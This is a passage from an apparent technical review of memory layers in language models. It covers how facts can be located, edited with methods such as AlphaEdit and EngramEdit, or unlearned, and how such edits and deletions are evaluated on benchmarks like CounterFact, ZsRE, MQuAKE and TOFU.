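A developer could avoid overwriting anything by adding a new expert for each new subject. In *continual learning problem*, Lin objects that such a model accumulates conflicting knowledge. To name the current US president, it would have to favor the newest expert over all the older ones. It would also learn less from connections between old and new material. Lin also objects that one expert can be a large share of a model's parameters, while a memory can have millions of tiny slots. Updating slots would let the model overwrite outdated knowledge and keep the rest.

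The argument about conflict is strongest if the old fact is stored in the slots. In an additive retrofit, it is stored in the frozen original layers, so the new memory has to outweigh them, much as a new expert would. The same is true of any fact that a model pretrained with memory stores outside its slots. Lin also has a commercial interest in the question. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Lin has since co-founded Engram, a company that works on memory and continual learning.

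Retrieval is a simpler option for facts. The developer adds a document to a database, and the model reads it when a question requires it. No parameters change, so the model forgets nothing, and replacing an outdated document takes effect at once. But as Goyal and colleagues note, the answer depends on finding the right document. Lin argues that this is especially hard in coding, where half the challenge is knowing that a similar past problem exists, and that a model should get better with practice instead of looking up old sessions. Hou and colleagues describe a partial solution in which systems save reusable procedures in a library of skills outside the model.

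Lin and colleagues did not test their method against retrieval, so their experiments give no reason to prefer it to retrieval for adding a thousand trivia facts. The better argument for changing parameters is that a model might acquire skills it can't look up. So far, there is better evidence of this for self-distillation, from training on three skills in sequence, than for sparse memory finetuning.

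## Can one find and inspect the slots that hold a fact?

If a model looks facts up in an outside database, a developer can open the document that an answer came from. A memory layer has no documents, but a developer can keep an access log of the slots the model reads for any question. Saying that slots "hold" a fact could mean that the model reads them when it recalls the fact, that changing them would change the answer, or that the model stores the fact only there. An access log is direct evidence only of reading. A developer also needs to know that the slots affect the answer to correct a fact, and that the model has no other copy to delete one.

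### The core set

In their TriviaQA experiment, Lin and colleagues looked for the slots that hold individual facts. For each fact, they identified the slots that the model read for every training paraphrase and also for the question. This "core set" typically contained 100 to 500 slots, while the model reads roughly 1,000 to 100,000 for a whole batch. They give three examples, along with the number of trainable slots the model needed to learn each answer.

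| Fact | Slots in the core set | Trainable slots needed |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin received a four-year ban | 477 | 25 |
| The cat in *Rising Damp* was called Vienna | 169 | 25 |
| Walter Hagen was the first US-born winner of the British Open | 193 | 100 |

The trainable slots are the ones that TF-IDF ranked highest, and they don't have to belong to the core set. Lin and colleagues shaded each token by how many core or trainable slots the model read there, and found that the two patterns generally matched. Both patterns often lined up with the boundaries of names. This is encouraging because the ranking doesn't use the question, but they judged the match by eye and gave no figure for the overlap. The lowest setting in their published sweep was 25 slots, so fewer might have been enough for the first two facts.

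The core set probably includes many slots that have little to do with the fact. Its definition doesn't correct for background use, so a slot the model reads for nearly every English sentence will be in nearly every core set. A simple control would be to count how many slots the paraphrases of one fact share with a question about a different fact, but Lin and colleagues don't report one.

Even the more specific slots may not contain the answer, because models often recognise a name in stages. Cheng and colleagues reproduce an example in which a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales" and, at the third layer, still represents Wales as a country in Europe. A slot that the model reads at the end of "Michelle Smith-de Bruin" might help identify her as a swimmer but contain nothing about the ban.

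The number of slots needed to write a fact shows how much space an update takes, but it doesn't show where pretraining stored the fact either. In this model, 25 slots contain 25,600 adjustable numbers. Training can adjust them to make the model answer "Vienna" whether it previously stored that fact in other slots, in its feedforward layers or not at all.

It's also unlikely that each fact has its own slots. At 300 slots per fact, a memory of a million slots could hold only about 3,300 facts, and a model that can answer a good share of random trivia questions probably stores many more. Either facts share slots or the model stores most of them elsewhere. Related designs offer some evidence of sharing. *MemoryLLM* (2026) treats feedforward layers as a lookup by token and reports that tokens with similar meanings activate similar keys.

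### Reading a slot without depending on it

A model can read a memory constantly and hardly use it. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on two language models, describes n-gram memory tables with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The models look up 16 rows at every position, yet removing the tables made little difference. One suggested reason is that common and rare phrases collided on the same rows. An access log for these models would therefore include many reads that had almost no effect.

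For a memory layer, a log could also record each slot's softmax weight and the gate value, but even a large contribution might not affect the answer after passing through the later layers. The direct test is to clear the slots, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. Lin and colleagues did not do this with their core sets, and no published study seems to have done it for single facts in a trained memory layer.

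Clearing all 477 slots in a core set could spoil the answer simply by damaging general-purpose slots, so the researcher would also have to test unrelated questions and clear equally busy slots outside the set. Clearing only one slot could leave the answer intact even if that slot contained part of it, because the model may draw on several slots at once. Zhao and Jones traced the retrieval of a six-digit number through 16 slots across two layers of their rapidly rewritten memory. Most of the slots contained the right digits and some did not, but the model combined them into the correct number.

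*Delta N-gram* reports a test of this kind on an n-gram table, into which a small trained network writes new text without computing gradients. In each of 16 test cases, an early prototype stored one fact and then a second. Afterwards it could still answer 14 of the 16 questions about the first facts. Restoring ten rows to their values before the second write brought this back to 16, but correct answers about the second facts fell from 12 to 2. The ten rows corresponded to the fixed wording of the question and affected answers about old and new facts alike, so it would be wrong to assign them to either.

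In a later experiment in the same paper, all 448 recall prompts ended with the same template, so the model read the same 16 rows at the position where it began its answer. A log of that position would be identical for every question, so it couldn't be used to tell facts apart.

### Looking for facts in ordinary models

Researchers were trying to locate facts in dense models long before sparse memory finetuning. The key-value reading of feedforward layers by Geva and colleagues, described earlier, made this seem feasible, but almost any layer can be written in key-value form. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) reviews a proof for linear layers trained by gradient descent. After $N$ training steps, the weights are

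$$W = W_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{N} x_n^{\top} e_n$$

where $W_0$ is the starting matrix, $x_n$ is the input at step $n$ and $e_n$ is the error signal multiplied by the learning rate. Each past input therefore acts as a key and each error signal as a value. But the finished model stores only the sum, from which nobody can read off the separate terms. A memory layer has the practical advantage that its slots remain separate after training.

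An early way to look for knowledge was probing, which trains a classifier to detect a property in a model's internal vectors. As *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) explains, a successful probe doesn't show that the property affects the model's predictions. Causal tracing addresses this by intervening. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then copies one internal vector from the clean run into the noisy run and measures how much of the probability returns:

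$$\text{effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noisy prompt, clean vector}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noisy prompt})$$

Researchers usually restore vectors from several adjacent layers at once. A large effect suggests that those layers carry information about the fact, and researchers have used such results to choose which layers to edit.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this choice was justified in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly, and traced each one through the feedforward layers. They then used ROME, which edits one such layer, to replace the true answer with a false one. If tracing finds the best place to edit, edits should work better where the traced effect is larger. The correlation between traced effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME usually edits, and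 close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, but tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", and suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

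This is a strong reason not to treat the 25 trainable slots in Lin and colleagues' examples as the place where a fact was stored. It doesn't show that tracing gives the wrong location, since Hase and colleagues think tracing and editing answer different questions. They used short English prompts about simple relations and models no larger than GPT-J, so the results might differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

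More recent work can isolate removable memories in ordinary networks. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, borrow four criteria from neuroscience, where an engram is the physical trace of a memory. The trace must respond to its own subject and not to others (specificity), and reproduce the internal activity linked to the memory (reactivation). Adding it to an untrained network should create the memory (sufficiency), and removing it should destroy the memory (necessity). For a layer with weights $W$, they estimate the trace as

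$$W^{+} = W\,\Sigma^{+}(\Sigma^{+} + \Sigma^{-})^{\dagger}$$

where $\Sigma^{+}$ summarises the layer's inputs on text about the target, $\Sigma^{-}$ does the same for reference text, and $\dagger$ denotes a generalised matrix inverse. In the simplest case, with one input direction, the formula is a proportion. If target text accounts for 90 per cent of the activity in that direction, 90 per cent of the weight goes into the trace. The idea is similar to ranking slots against a background corpus, except that it divides up every weight instead of choosing a few slots.

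Kwon and colleagues tested removal on Llama-3.2-1B with TOFU, a benchmark that uses invented authors. The exact memorisation score fell from 1.00 to 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the best of the slower methods that retrain the model. Their method did worse on the privacy score, reaching 0.65 while the best alternative reached 0.95. A model that had never trained on the deleted material would get 1.00, so either some knowledge survived or the removal left detectable marks. The method found weights that the model needed to recite the text, but these results don't establish that it found every copy.

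The traces were concentrated in the query and key weights of the attention layers and the gate weights of the feedforward layers. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing about 0.02 per cent of Pythia-1B's parameters nearly eliminated its verbatim recall of the tested passages, with little effect on other text. Most of these parameters were also in attention layers. The analysis also linked memorisation to the token embeddings, but removal tests indicated that this link was a by-product of training and not a cause.

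Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, swapped the attention values from two prompts and found that models tended to answer as if given the other prompt. This is weaker evidence about storage, because the swapped values also carry the content of the other prompt. Still, a model with a memory layer has attention in every block, so its attention weights could well hold part of a fact that also involves the slots.

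### What an auditor could learn from an update

Slots are more useful for tracking a known change than for finding old knowledge. An auditor with copies of a model from before and after sparse memory finetuning can compare them to see exactly which slots changed and by how much. The comparison also shows any unintended changes, such as unselected slots that weight decay has shrunk. After full finetuning, the same comparison would list almost every parameter. A LoRA update is just as easy to isolate, but it can affect every input.

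The auditor can then run other texts through the model and record which ones cause it to read the changed slots. If the model reads none of the changed slots at any position in a text, and the rest of the model is the same, its output for that text can't have changed. If it reads any of them, the output may or may not have changed.

This guarantee is most useful after a small update. Lin and colleagues' model makes at most 2,560 slot reads for a 20-token question. If those reads were random, the chance of reading at least one of 500 changed slots would be about 72 per cent. The actual chance should be lower, since TF-IDF favours slots that ordinary text seldom uses. But adding 100 facts, with separate selections of 500 slots, would change 50,000 slots, and most questions would probably read at least one of them. The auditor would then have to measure how much each change matters.

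*Delta N-gram* includes an audit of this kind. Its method stores updates as a separate patch on the table of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, so the original rows remain available for comparison. After 35,000 writes of examples about word forms, the model's internal vectors had changed greatly for 128 unrelated mathematics prompts, all ending with "Solution:" and a new line. The audit used only the hash functions, without running the model, to identify the 16 rows read at the end of these prompts. Eight belonged to the full three-token ending, and the updates had not changed them. The other eight belonged to the colon and new line, which also followed the word "Input" in every training example. Each of these rows had therefore received 35,000 writes, and its patch was 4 to 10 times as large as the original row.

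Clearing the patches on those eight rows gave the following results.

| Measure on mathematics prompts | After the updates | With eight patches cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Change in vectors at layer 2, where the table feeds in | 188.0% | 2.9% |
| Change in vectors at the model's output layer | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| Loss on the correct answers (0.904 before the updates) | 0.846 | 0.902 |

The eight rows caused nearly all of the early change, which was large and unintended but not harmful. The rows had made the model slightly better at predicting the answers, and clearing them removed almost all of that benefit.

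Looking only at the last position would also have missed much of the change. On programming prompts, the vectors at that position changed by 1 to 3 per cent at layer 2 but by 24 per cent at the output layer, because attention brought in changes from earlier positions. These results come from one model and one training seed. A memory layer would also be harder to audit in this way, because the auditor would have to run the model to see which slots it reads.

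### What the slots would not reveal

None of this shows in plain words what a slot contains. A value is a list of numbers, and in Lin and colleagues' model ten more blocks process the layer's output. An auditor could compare the result with the vectors the model uses to score possible next words, but the match may be poor. Li found that an n-gram table row calculated directly from the desired answer pointed towards that answer, with a cosine similarity of 0.59 to 0.65 (1 would be a perfect match). A row trained to produce the answer need not resemble the vector for any single word.

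Zhao and Jones could say what their slots contained because the model had just written them from a known text. Slots learned in pretraining have no known source text, but some newer designs narrow down what a slot might be for. In *MoME* (2026), each token has a fixed row of candidate slots, and the model selects a few of them at each position. An auditor could therefore list the tokens that can reach a given slot, but the list wouldn't show what the slot contributes when the model reads it.

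An auditor also can't tell from the changed slots alone what the developer taught the model, and has to guess at subjects and test them. This might be easier with an n-gram table, since the auditor could hash a list of names and check whether their rows had changed, although a match would show only that an update had touched those rows.

Showing that a model lacks a fact is even harder. Comparing two versions of a model does not reveal knowledge that both share. If a model reads none of the slots that an auditor associates with a fact when given a question, it may read other slots or not need the memory at all. Lin and colleagues' model has one memory layer and 21 ordinary feedforward layers, and a log of slot accesses does not cover the feedforward layers.

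## Can a fact be corrected by rewriting its slots?

Suppose Velmark Foods, an invented company, replaces its chief executive, Ana Ruiz, with Paul Osei. A model trained before the change will keep answering "Ana Ruiz". A good correction has to change the answers to more than one question and leave other answers unchanged, so researchers test a knowledge edit in four ways.

| Test | Example prompt | Wanted result |
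|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "The chief executive of Velmark Foods is" | Paul Osei |
| Generalization | "Who runs Velmark Foods?" | Paul Osei |
| Specificity | "The chief executive of Orrin Dairy is" | Same answer as before |
| Consequences | "Where was the chief executive of Velmark Foods born?" | Osei's birthplace |

Most of the scores below come from three benchmarks. CounterFact replaces true facts with false ones, for example by changing the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. ZsRE supplies correct answers to factual questions. MQuAKE tests the consequences of an edit with questions that combine two to four facts.

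The scoring is more lenient than the tests' names suggest. An edit passes on CounterFact if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. A model that chose between the two at random would score about 50 per cent. On ZsRE, the model sees the correct answer's earlier tokens when it predicts each new one. Only MQuAKE requires the model to write out the correct answer itself.

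### Editing a dense model

The best-known editors treat one matrix of a feedforward layer as a store of keys and values. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) explains that the matrix $W$ turns a key $k$, which represents the entity, into a value $v$, which represents a relation and its answer. To edit the Velmark fact, the developer records $k$ at the last token of the company's name. The developer then adds an adjustable vector to the layer's output and trains only that vector until the model predicts "Paul Osei". The adjusted output is the target value, $v^*$. Finally, the developer finds a change $\Delta$ to the matrix that makes it produce $v^*$ from $k$ while changing its outputs for other keys as little as possible.

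Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MuEdit*, set out the main editors as least-squares problems. ROME handles one fact at a time:

$$\min_{\Delta} \|\Delta K_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (W + \Delta)k = v^*$$

The columns of $K_0$ are keys from ordinary text, so $\Delta K_0$ is the unwanted change in their outputs. With $C = K_0K_0^{\top}$, the solution is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v^* - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

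The factor $C^{-1}$ steers the change away from directions that ordinary keys use heavily.

MEMIT edits many facts at once. It puts their keys into $K_1$ and their target values into $V_1$, and accepts an approximate fit:

$$\min_{\Delta} \|(W + \Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta K_0\|^2$$

AlphaEdit is stricter about old knowledge. It uses a matrix $P$ that removes every direction the old keys use, so that $PK_0 = 0$, and it changes $W$ only by $\Delta P$:

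$$\min_{\Delta} \|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta P\|^2$$

Here $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the second term protects.

A small example shows the appeal and the limit of this approach. Let the keys have two entries and the layer a single output, with $W = (2, 1)$. An old fact has the key (1, 0), so its output is 2. Velmark's key is (1, 1), which gives 3, and the edit requires 5. Adding (1, 1) to $W$ achieves that but raises the old fact's output to 3. Adding (0, 2) instead also gives 5 and leaves the old output at 2, which is the kind of change AlphaEdit is designed to find. If a second old fact has the key (0, 1), any edit to Velmark must change the output of at least one old fact. Real keys have thousands of entries, and AlphaEdit treats a direction as free if the old keys have almost no component along it. Its guarantee covers only the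 sample of keys in $K_0$.

*Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the three editors on GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The first three columns of scores are from CounterFact.

| Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) | Stability near the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 20.7 | 23.4 | 78.7 | 100 |
| ROME | 52.9 | 51.7 | 52.4 | 54.1 |
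| MEMIT | 96.3 | 87.3 | 67.6 | 65.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.6 | 95.1 | 70.1 | 67.7 |

ROME does little better than chance here, although it succeeded almost every time in the tests of single edits described earlier. For the last column, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the token vectors of each prompt and compared the model's final vectors before and after editing, with 100 meaning no change. Even AlphaEdit changed the final vectors considerably. This is evidence that editing changes how the model processes nearby inputs, but the noisy inputs don't correspond to real sentences, so it doesn't show that the model answers real questions wrongly.

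Park and colleagues trace some of the unwanted change to the key $k$. Part of $k$ represents features common to many names, such as being a proper noun, so an edit to Velmark can also affect facts about other companies. Removing the shared part preserved other facts much better than AlphaEdit did.

### Does AlphaEdit hold up?

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran AlphaEdit with its original code. After 2,000 edits to each of the three models in the original study, they obtained nearly the published scores, with efficacy above 99 per cent on CounterFact. The method also worked on Qwen2.5-3B and two small Llama models, but it failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, where efficacy ended below 50 per cent. They suspect that AlphaEdit does not suit the design of these two models. Gemma-2, for instance, rescales the output of each feedforward layer, so a change to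 the matrix may not have the effect that AlphaEdit calculated.

They then continued to 10,000 edits on four models. By 5,000 edits, efficacy had fallen to between 48 and 49 per cent on all four, which is about chance. On GPT-J it was back at 98 per cent by 10,000 edits, which is hard to explain if the method had run out of free directions. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether that recovery is real or an evaluation error, so 5,000 edits is not a dependable limit. The damage to general ability looks more consistent. Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

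The edited models also wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan found a probable fault in the text-generation code, but the problem remained after they replaced it. They couldn't determine whether the cause was another fault or the edits themselves. Efficacy, generalization and specificity would not reveal such damage, because they depend only on the probabilities of given answers.

Editing may fail sooner when the edits cover different kinds of knowledge. Liang and colleagues report that AlphaEdit often loses earlier edits when later ones come from another domain, for example when a developer edits company facts and then how the model classifies sentiment. Each domain has its own keys to protect, and few directions may be free in both domains.

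### Leaving the original weights alone

A side memory avoids the algebra by leaving the original weights unchanged and storing each edit in an added component, which the model uses when it answers. GRACE and WISE are well-known examples. According to Park and colleagues, the drawback is that both the store and the work of searching it grow with every edit.

A side memory also needs a way to determine when an edit applies. The Velmark edit should affect "Who runs Velmark Foods?" but not "Who founded Velmark Foods?". An n-gram memory table has a simple built-in rule, since the last few tokens determine which rows the model reads.

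### How EngramEdit changes a fact

Cai and colleagues built their method, EngramEdit, around that rule. To correct the Velmark fact, it works as follows:

1. The model writes four other ways of asking for the chief executive, with different words just before the company's name.
2. In all five versions, including the original prompt, the method adds the same adjustable vector to the table's output at the last token of the name. It trains this vector until the model predicts "Paul Osei". The result is the required change, $\delta$.
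3. The method lists the phrases of two, three and four tokens that end at that position in each version.
4. It calculates a single change for each phrase, so that the changes in each version add up to roughly $\delta$.

The wording before the name matters because it determines which longer phrases the table looks up there. The last step is another least-squares problem:

$$\min_U \|AU - B\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j\|u_j\|^2, \qquad U = (A^{\top}A + \Lambda)^{-1}A^{\top}B$$

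Each row of $A$ represents one version of a fact, and each column represents one phrase. An entry is 1 if the version uses the phrase and 0 otherwise. The matching row of $B$ is the required $\delta$, and row $j$ of $U$ is $u_j$, the change for phrase $j$. The matrix $\Lambda$ has the penalties $\lambda_j$ on its diagonal. The penalties are larger for phrases that are short or common in Wikipedia, because unrelated text is more likely to use them.

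Suppose that every word is one token and that Wikipedia doesn't mention Velmark. In "The chief executive of Velmark Foods", the three phrases are "Velmark Foods", "of Velmark Foods" and "executive of Velmark Foods". With the method's default settings, their penalties are 0.41, 0.11 and 0.06. If the method used only this version, the phrases would receive about 8, 31 and 57 per cent of $\delta$. A new question that shared only "Velmark Foods" would get about 8 per cent of the change it needs. If the method used five versions that shared only "Velmark Foods", that phrase would receive about 31 per cent. Paraphrases therefore move more of the correction to the name, which appears however the user words the question.

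EngramEdit leaves the rows of the pretrained table unchanged. It stores the change for each exact phrase separately and adds it to the table's output whenever that phrase occurs. This prevents two edited phrases from colliding on one hashed row, but it also makes EngramEdit partly a side memory. The results below show that a model can use corrections delivered through its n-gram table, but not that overwriting the hashed rows would work as well.

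### What the edits achieved

Cai and colleagues tested EngramEdit on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in its n-gram table. They made 2,000 edits on CounterFact and 2,000 on ZsRE, in batches of 100. The results table gives efficacy, generalization and specificity, in that order, as percentages. Expert finetuning, UnKE and MoEEdit change the feedforward experts. Memory finetuning trains the changes for the phrases that end at the subject's last token in the original prompt.

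| Method | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 9.5 / 11.2 / 86.8 | 36.9 / 36.5 / 41.6 |
| Expert finetuning | 94.9 / 63.6 / 43.8 | 76.7 / 76.8 / 43.1 |
| UnKE | 84.5 / 58.0 / 47.5 | 86.9 / 79.0 / 49.9 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 / 67.1 / 63.5 | 85.1 / 78.7 / 44.4 |
| Memory finetuning | 99.0 / 59.1 / 85.2 | 66.9 / 56.5 / 36.9 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 / 97.0 / 85.2 | 97.3 / 93.7 / 38.3 |

EngramEdit's biggest lead is on rephrased prompts, partly because it had the four paraphrases and the other methods did not in these runs. When Cai and colleagues gave the same paraphrases to memory finetuning, its generalization on CounterFact rose from 59.1 to 90.7 per cent. On ZsRE it rose only from 56.5 to 64.2 per cent, so the joint calculation seems to matter more there. MoEEdit got worse with the paraphrases on both benchmarks.

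Which method is more specific depends on the benchmark. CounterFact's unrelated prompts are about similar facts, such as another person's native language, and EngramEdit preserved these much better than MoEEdit did. On ZsRE, where the unrelated questions cover all sorts of subjects, EngramEdit kept about 87 per cent of the predictions that had been correct before editing, while MoEEdit kept about 94 per cent. Changing only the memory therefore doesn't always preserve unrelated knowledge better than changing the network.

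After 5,000 CounterFact edits, the model kept over 96 per cent of its average score on six language tasks used to test general ability. Its score fell most on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each task had only 100 questions, however, so small losses would be hard to detect.

Cai and colleagues did not run ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, so these results don't directly compare with the three dense editors described above. They left out AlphaEdit because its formula applies to a single dense matrix, whereas LongCat-Flash-Lite divides the work among experts. MoEEdit is the closest substitute, since it also confines changes to directions that old inputs don't use. The GPT2-XL scores come from a much smaller and older model, so they can't replace a direct comparison.

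LongCat-Flash-Lite also has no gate on its table. Cai and colleagues derive a version of their method for gated tables but don't test it. Researchers could test it on *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, whose weights, including its Engram tables, are public.

### Do the consequences change too?

If a model is corrected to name Osei as Velmark's chief executive, and Osei was born in Accra, the model should answer "Accra" when asked where Velmark's chief executive was born. Cai and colleagues tested this kind of question with edits from 3,000 MQuAKE cases. When the model had to answer at once, EngramEdit got about 6 per cent of the cases right, roughly the same as expert finetuning. When the model could write out its reasoning first, EngramEdit got about 25 per cent right and the best alternative about 8.5 per cent.

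The written reasoning probably helps because it puts into the text a name that the model needs for its next lookup in the table. For example, after writing "The chief executive of Velmark Foods is", the model reads the changed phrases and continues with "Paul Osei", and it can then look for Osei's birthplace. Without the written reasoning, Osei's name may never appear in the text. Accuracy was 37 per cent on questions that combined two facts and 15 per cent on those that combined four.

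So the best method still failed on three quarters of the cases, even though a case counted as correct if the model correctly answered any one of several wordings of its question. The near-perfect scores on CounterFact and ZsRE are therefore a poor guide to whether an edited model will use a correction properly.

### When the name is too common or missing

The model retrieves the change for "Velmark Foods" wherever those two words occur together, including in a sentence about a new factory. EngramEdit tries to limit side effects by penalising changes to the model's predictions after "Velmark Foods is a". But CounterFact measures specificity with facts about other subjects, and ZsRE with unrelated questions. Neither tests whether the model still gives the right location for Velmark's headquarters, although a change tied to the company's name seems most likely to damage other facts about that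 company.

Names inside other names cause a similar problem. An edit about New York changes the phrase "New York", which also appears in "New York Times". After 2,000 edits on CounterFact, the model gave wrong answers to 3.2 per cent of the unrelated prompts it had previously answered correctly. About four fifths of these errors were on prompts that contained phrases changed only for other facts. When Cai and colleagues edited only four-token phrases, specificity rose slightly to 87.4 per cent, but generalization fell to 57.8 per cent. Also allowing changes to single tokens, such as "Foods", reduced specificity from 85.2 to 74.6 per cent.

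Two corrections can also interfere with each other when they change the same phrase. After 5,000 edits, only 433 facts shared a changed phrase with another edited fact, yet they accounted for 48 of the 49 failures on the original prompts. Updating everything about Velmark, from its chief executive to its headquarters, would make edited facts share phrases much more often than they do in CounterFact.

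The opposite problem arises when the prompt doesn't contain the changed phrase. About 98 per cent of CounterFact's rephrased prompts contained at least one phrase changed for the relevant fact, and the remaining 2 per cent produced half of the failures. The rephrased prompts vary the wording around the name but keep the name. The paraphrases that EngramEdit generates must also keep it.

Cai and colleagues did not test aliases or pronouns. Under the lookup rule, if a user asks who runs "Velmark" or "the Leeds snack maker", the model will probably still name Ruiz, because the phrase "Velmark Foods" never occurs. A developer could add versions with known aliases, but this would mean changing more phrases. A pronoun may be less of a problem if the full name comes earlier, as in "Velmark Foods is cutting jobs. Who runs it?", because the model reads the changed phrase in the first sentence and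 attention could carry the effect forward. But a question such as "Which company does Paul Osei run?" contains nothing that the edit changed.

### Swapping the vector for a whole token

Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, describe an even more direct kind of edit. Their models replace one of the three matrices in a feedforward layer with a table that has one row per token:

$$y = W_d\left(\text{silu}(W_g x) \odot U[t]\right)$$

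Here $U[t]$ is the row for the current token $t$, and the matrices $W_g$ and $W_d$ are the same for all tokens. In one demonstration, the prompt is "Country: Spain", but the researchers replace the row for "Spain" with the row for "Germany". The model then writes about Berlin instead of Madrid.

The edit needs no training, and anyone can see what it did. But it is more like replacing Spain with Germany than correcting a fact about Spain, since the new row carries whatever the model stores there about Germany. To give Velmark a new chief executive this way, a developer would need a row with the new name and everything else about the company unchanged. Many company names also span several tokens, each of which can occur in other names.

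### Memory layers with trained keys

Because a memory layer selects slots by context, it might handle aliases such as "the Leeds snack maker" better. But questions about Velmark's founder could select the same slots, so rewriting those slots could still damage neighbouring facts.

The sparse memory finetuning studies described earlier leave this question open, because none of them used CounterFact, ZsRE or MQuAKE. Lin and colleagues taught their model true answers but did not try to replace answers it had already learned, so their TriviaQA scores are weak evidence of how often it would name Osei instead of Ruiz.

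### The old answer remains

Cai and colleagues also switched off selected changes in the edited model. On average, each fact depended on fewer than five changed phrases. Switching off only those made the model fail on 5,228 of the 5,850 prompts it had passed, and on average it went back to favouring the original answer. Switching off the same number of changes belonging to other facts caused no failures. This direct test, which was missing for the core sets of memory slots, shows that the model depends on these few changes.

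It also shows that EngramEdit overrides the old answer without erasing it. This is useful when a company changes chief executive, because the model should still be able to answer questions about who ran Velmark before Osei. Keeping the old answer also lets a developer undo a mistaken edit by removing a few vectors.

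## Can a fact be deleted by clearing its slots?

Suppose the model can also recite Ana Ruiz's home address, which it learned from an old Velmark staff directory, and she asks the developer to delete it. An edit like EngramEdit's would not meet her request, because it would only override the address.

### What counts as deletion

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, defines exact unlearning by comparison with retraining. Let $A(D)$ be the model that training produces from the data $D$, and let $U$ be a procedure that removes the influence of one part of the data, $D_f$. Unlearning is exact if

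$$U(A(D), D_f) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus D_f)$$

where the sign in the middle means that both sides have the same probability distribution. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, for example in the order of the texts, so two runs on the same data produce different parameters.

A model that has stopped giving an answer can still be far from equivalent to one retrained without the fact. In tests by O'Neill and colleagues, facts that a model could no longer recall had typically kept most of the probability they gained from training on them.

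The strict test, however, is about specific data, and a model can learn the same fact from other texts. If Ruiz's address also appears in a court record, a model retrained without the staff directory may still output it. To delete the fact, the developer has to find every text that contains it.

Retraining a large language model for each deletion request takes far too much compute. SISA, an exact method that takes less, splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so a deletion requires retraining only one model. But each model learns only from its own shard, which is a serious drawback for a language model.

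### Forget quality

TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors mentioned earlier, makes it practical to compare unlearning with retraining. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. A researcher finetunes one model on all 200, then tries to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them, and finetunes a second model on only the remaining authors. Neither model could have learned the answers in pretraining, so repeating the finetuning is enough to show how a model without the data would behave.

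For each question about the unlearned authors, the benchmark computes a truth ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{average } \bar{p}(\text{wrong answer})}{\bar{p}(\text{right answer, reworded})}$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the probability that the model gives an answer, adjusted for the answer's length. Forget quality compares the two models' truth ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If $F(r)$ is the share of questions with a truth ratio of at most $r$, the test finds the largest gap between the two models:

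$$D = \max_r \left|F_{\text{unlearned}}(r) - F_{\text{retrained}}(r)\right|$$

Forget quality is the p-value of this gap, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large if both models' truth ratios came from the same distribution. A tiny value means that unlearning left a detectable difference between the models. Too much suppression can also cause this difference, because a model that gives the right answer an extremely low probability doesn't behave like one that never learned it.

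A high p-value is weaker evidence of deletion than it seems, especially for small deletions. With two authors, the test has only 40 questions, so the gap can reach about 0.30 before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the gap can reach about 0.10. The test also reduces each question to a single number, so a model could pass it and still store details that a different question would reveal.

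### Facts that other facts imply

Even a completely deleted fact may be easy to infer from related facts that remain. If a model no longer contains the fact that Paul Osei runs Velmark, but still contains the facts that he signs its annual report and chairs its executive meetings, a user can probably guess that he runs it.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, measured how often this happens. They chose 200 facts that each of two models (with 7 and 8 billion parameters) already knew, and applied five unlearning methods to delete them. They then asked the unlearned model about related facts, up to three steps away, and gave the ones it still believed to a second language model acting as a judge. The judge rated from 0 to 5 how well it could infer the deleted fact from them. The effectiveness score is the average relative drop in that rating, so 1 means complete removal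 and 0 means no effect.

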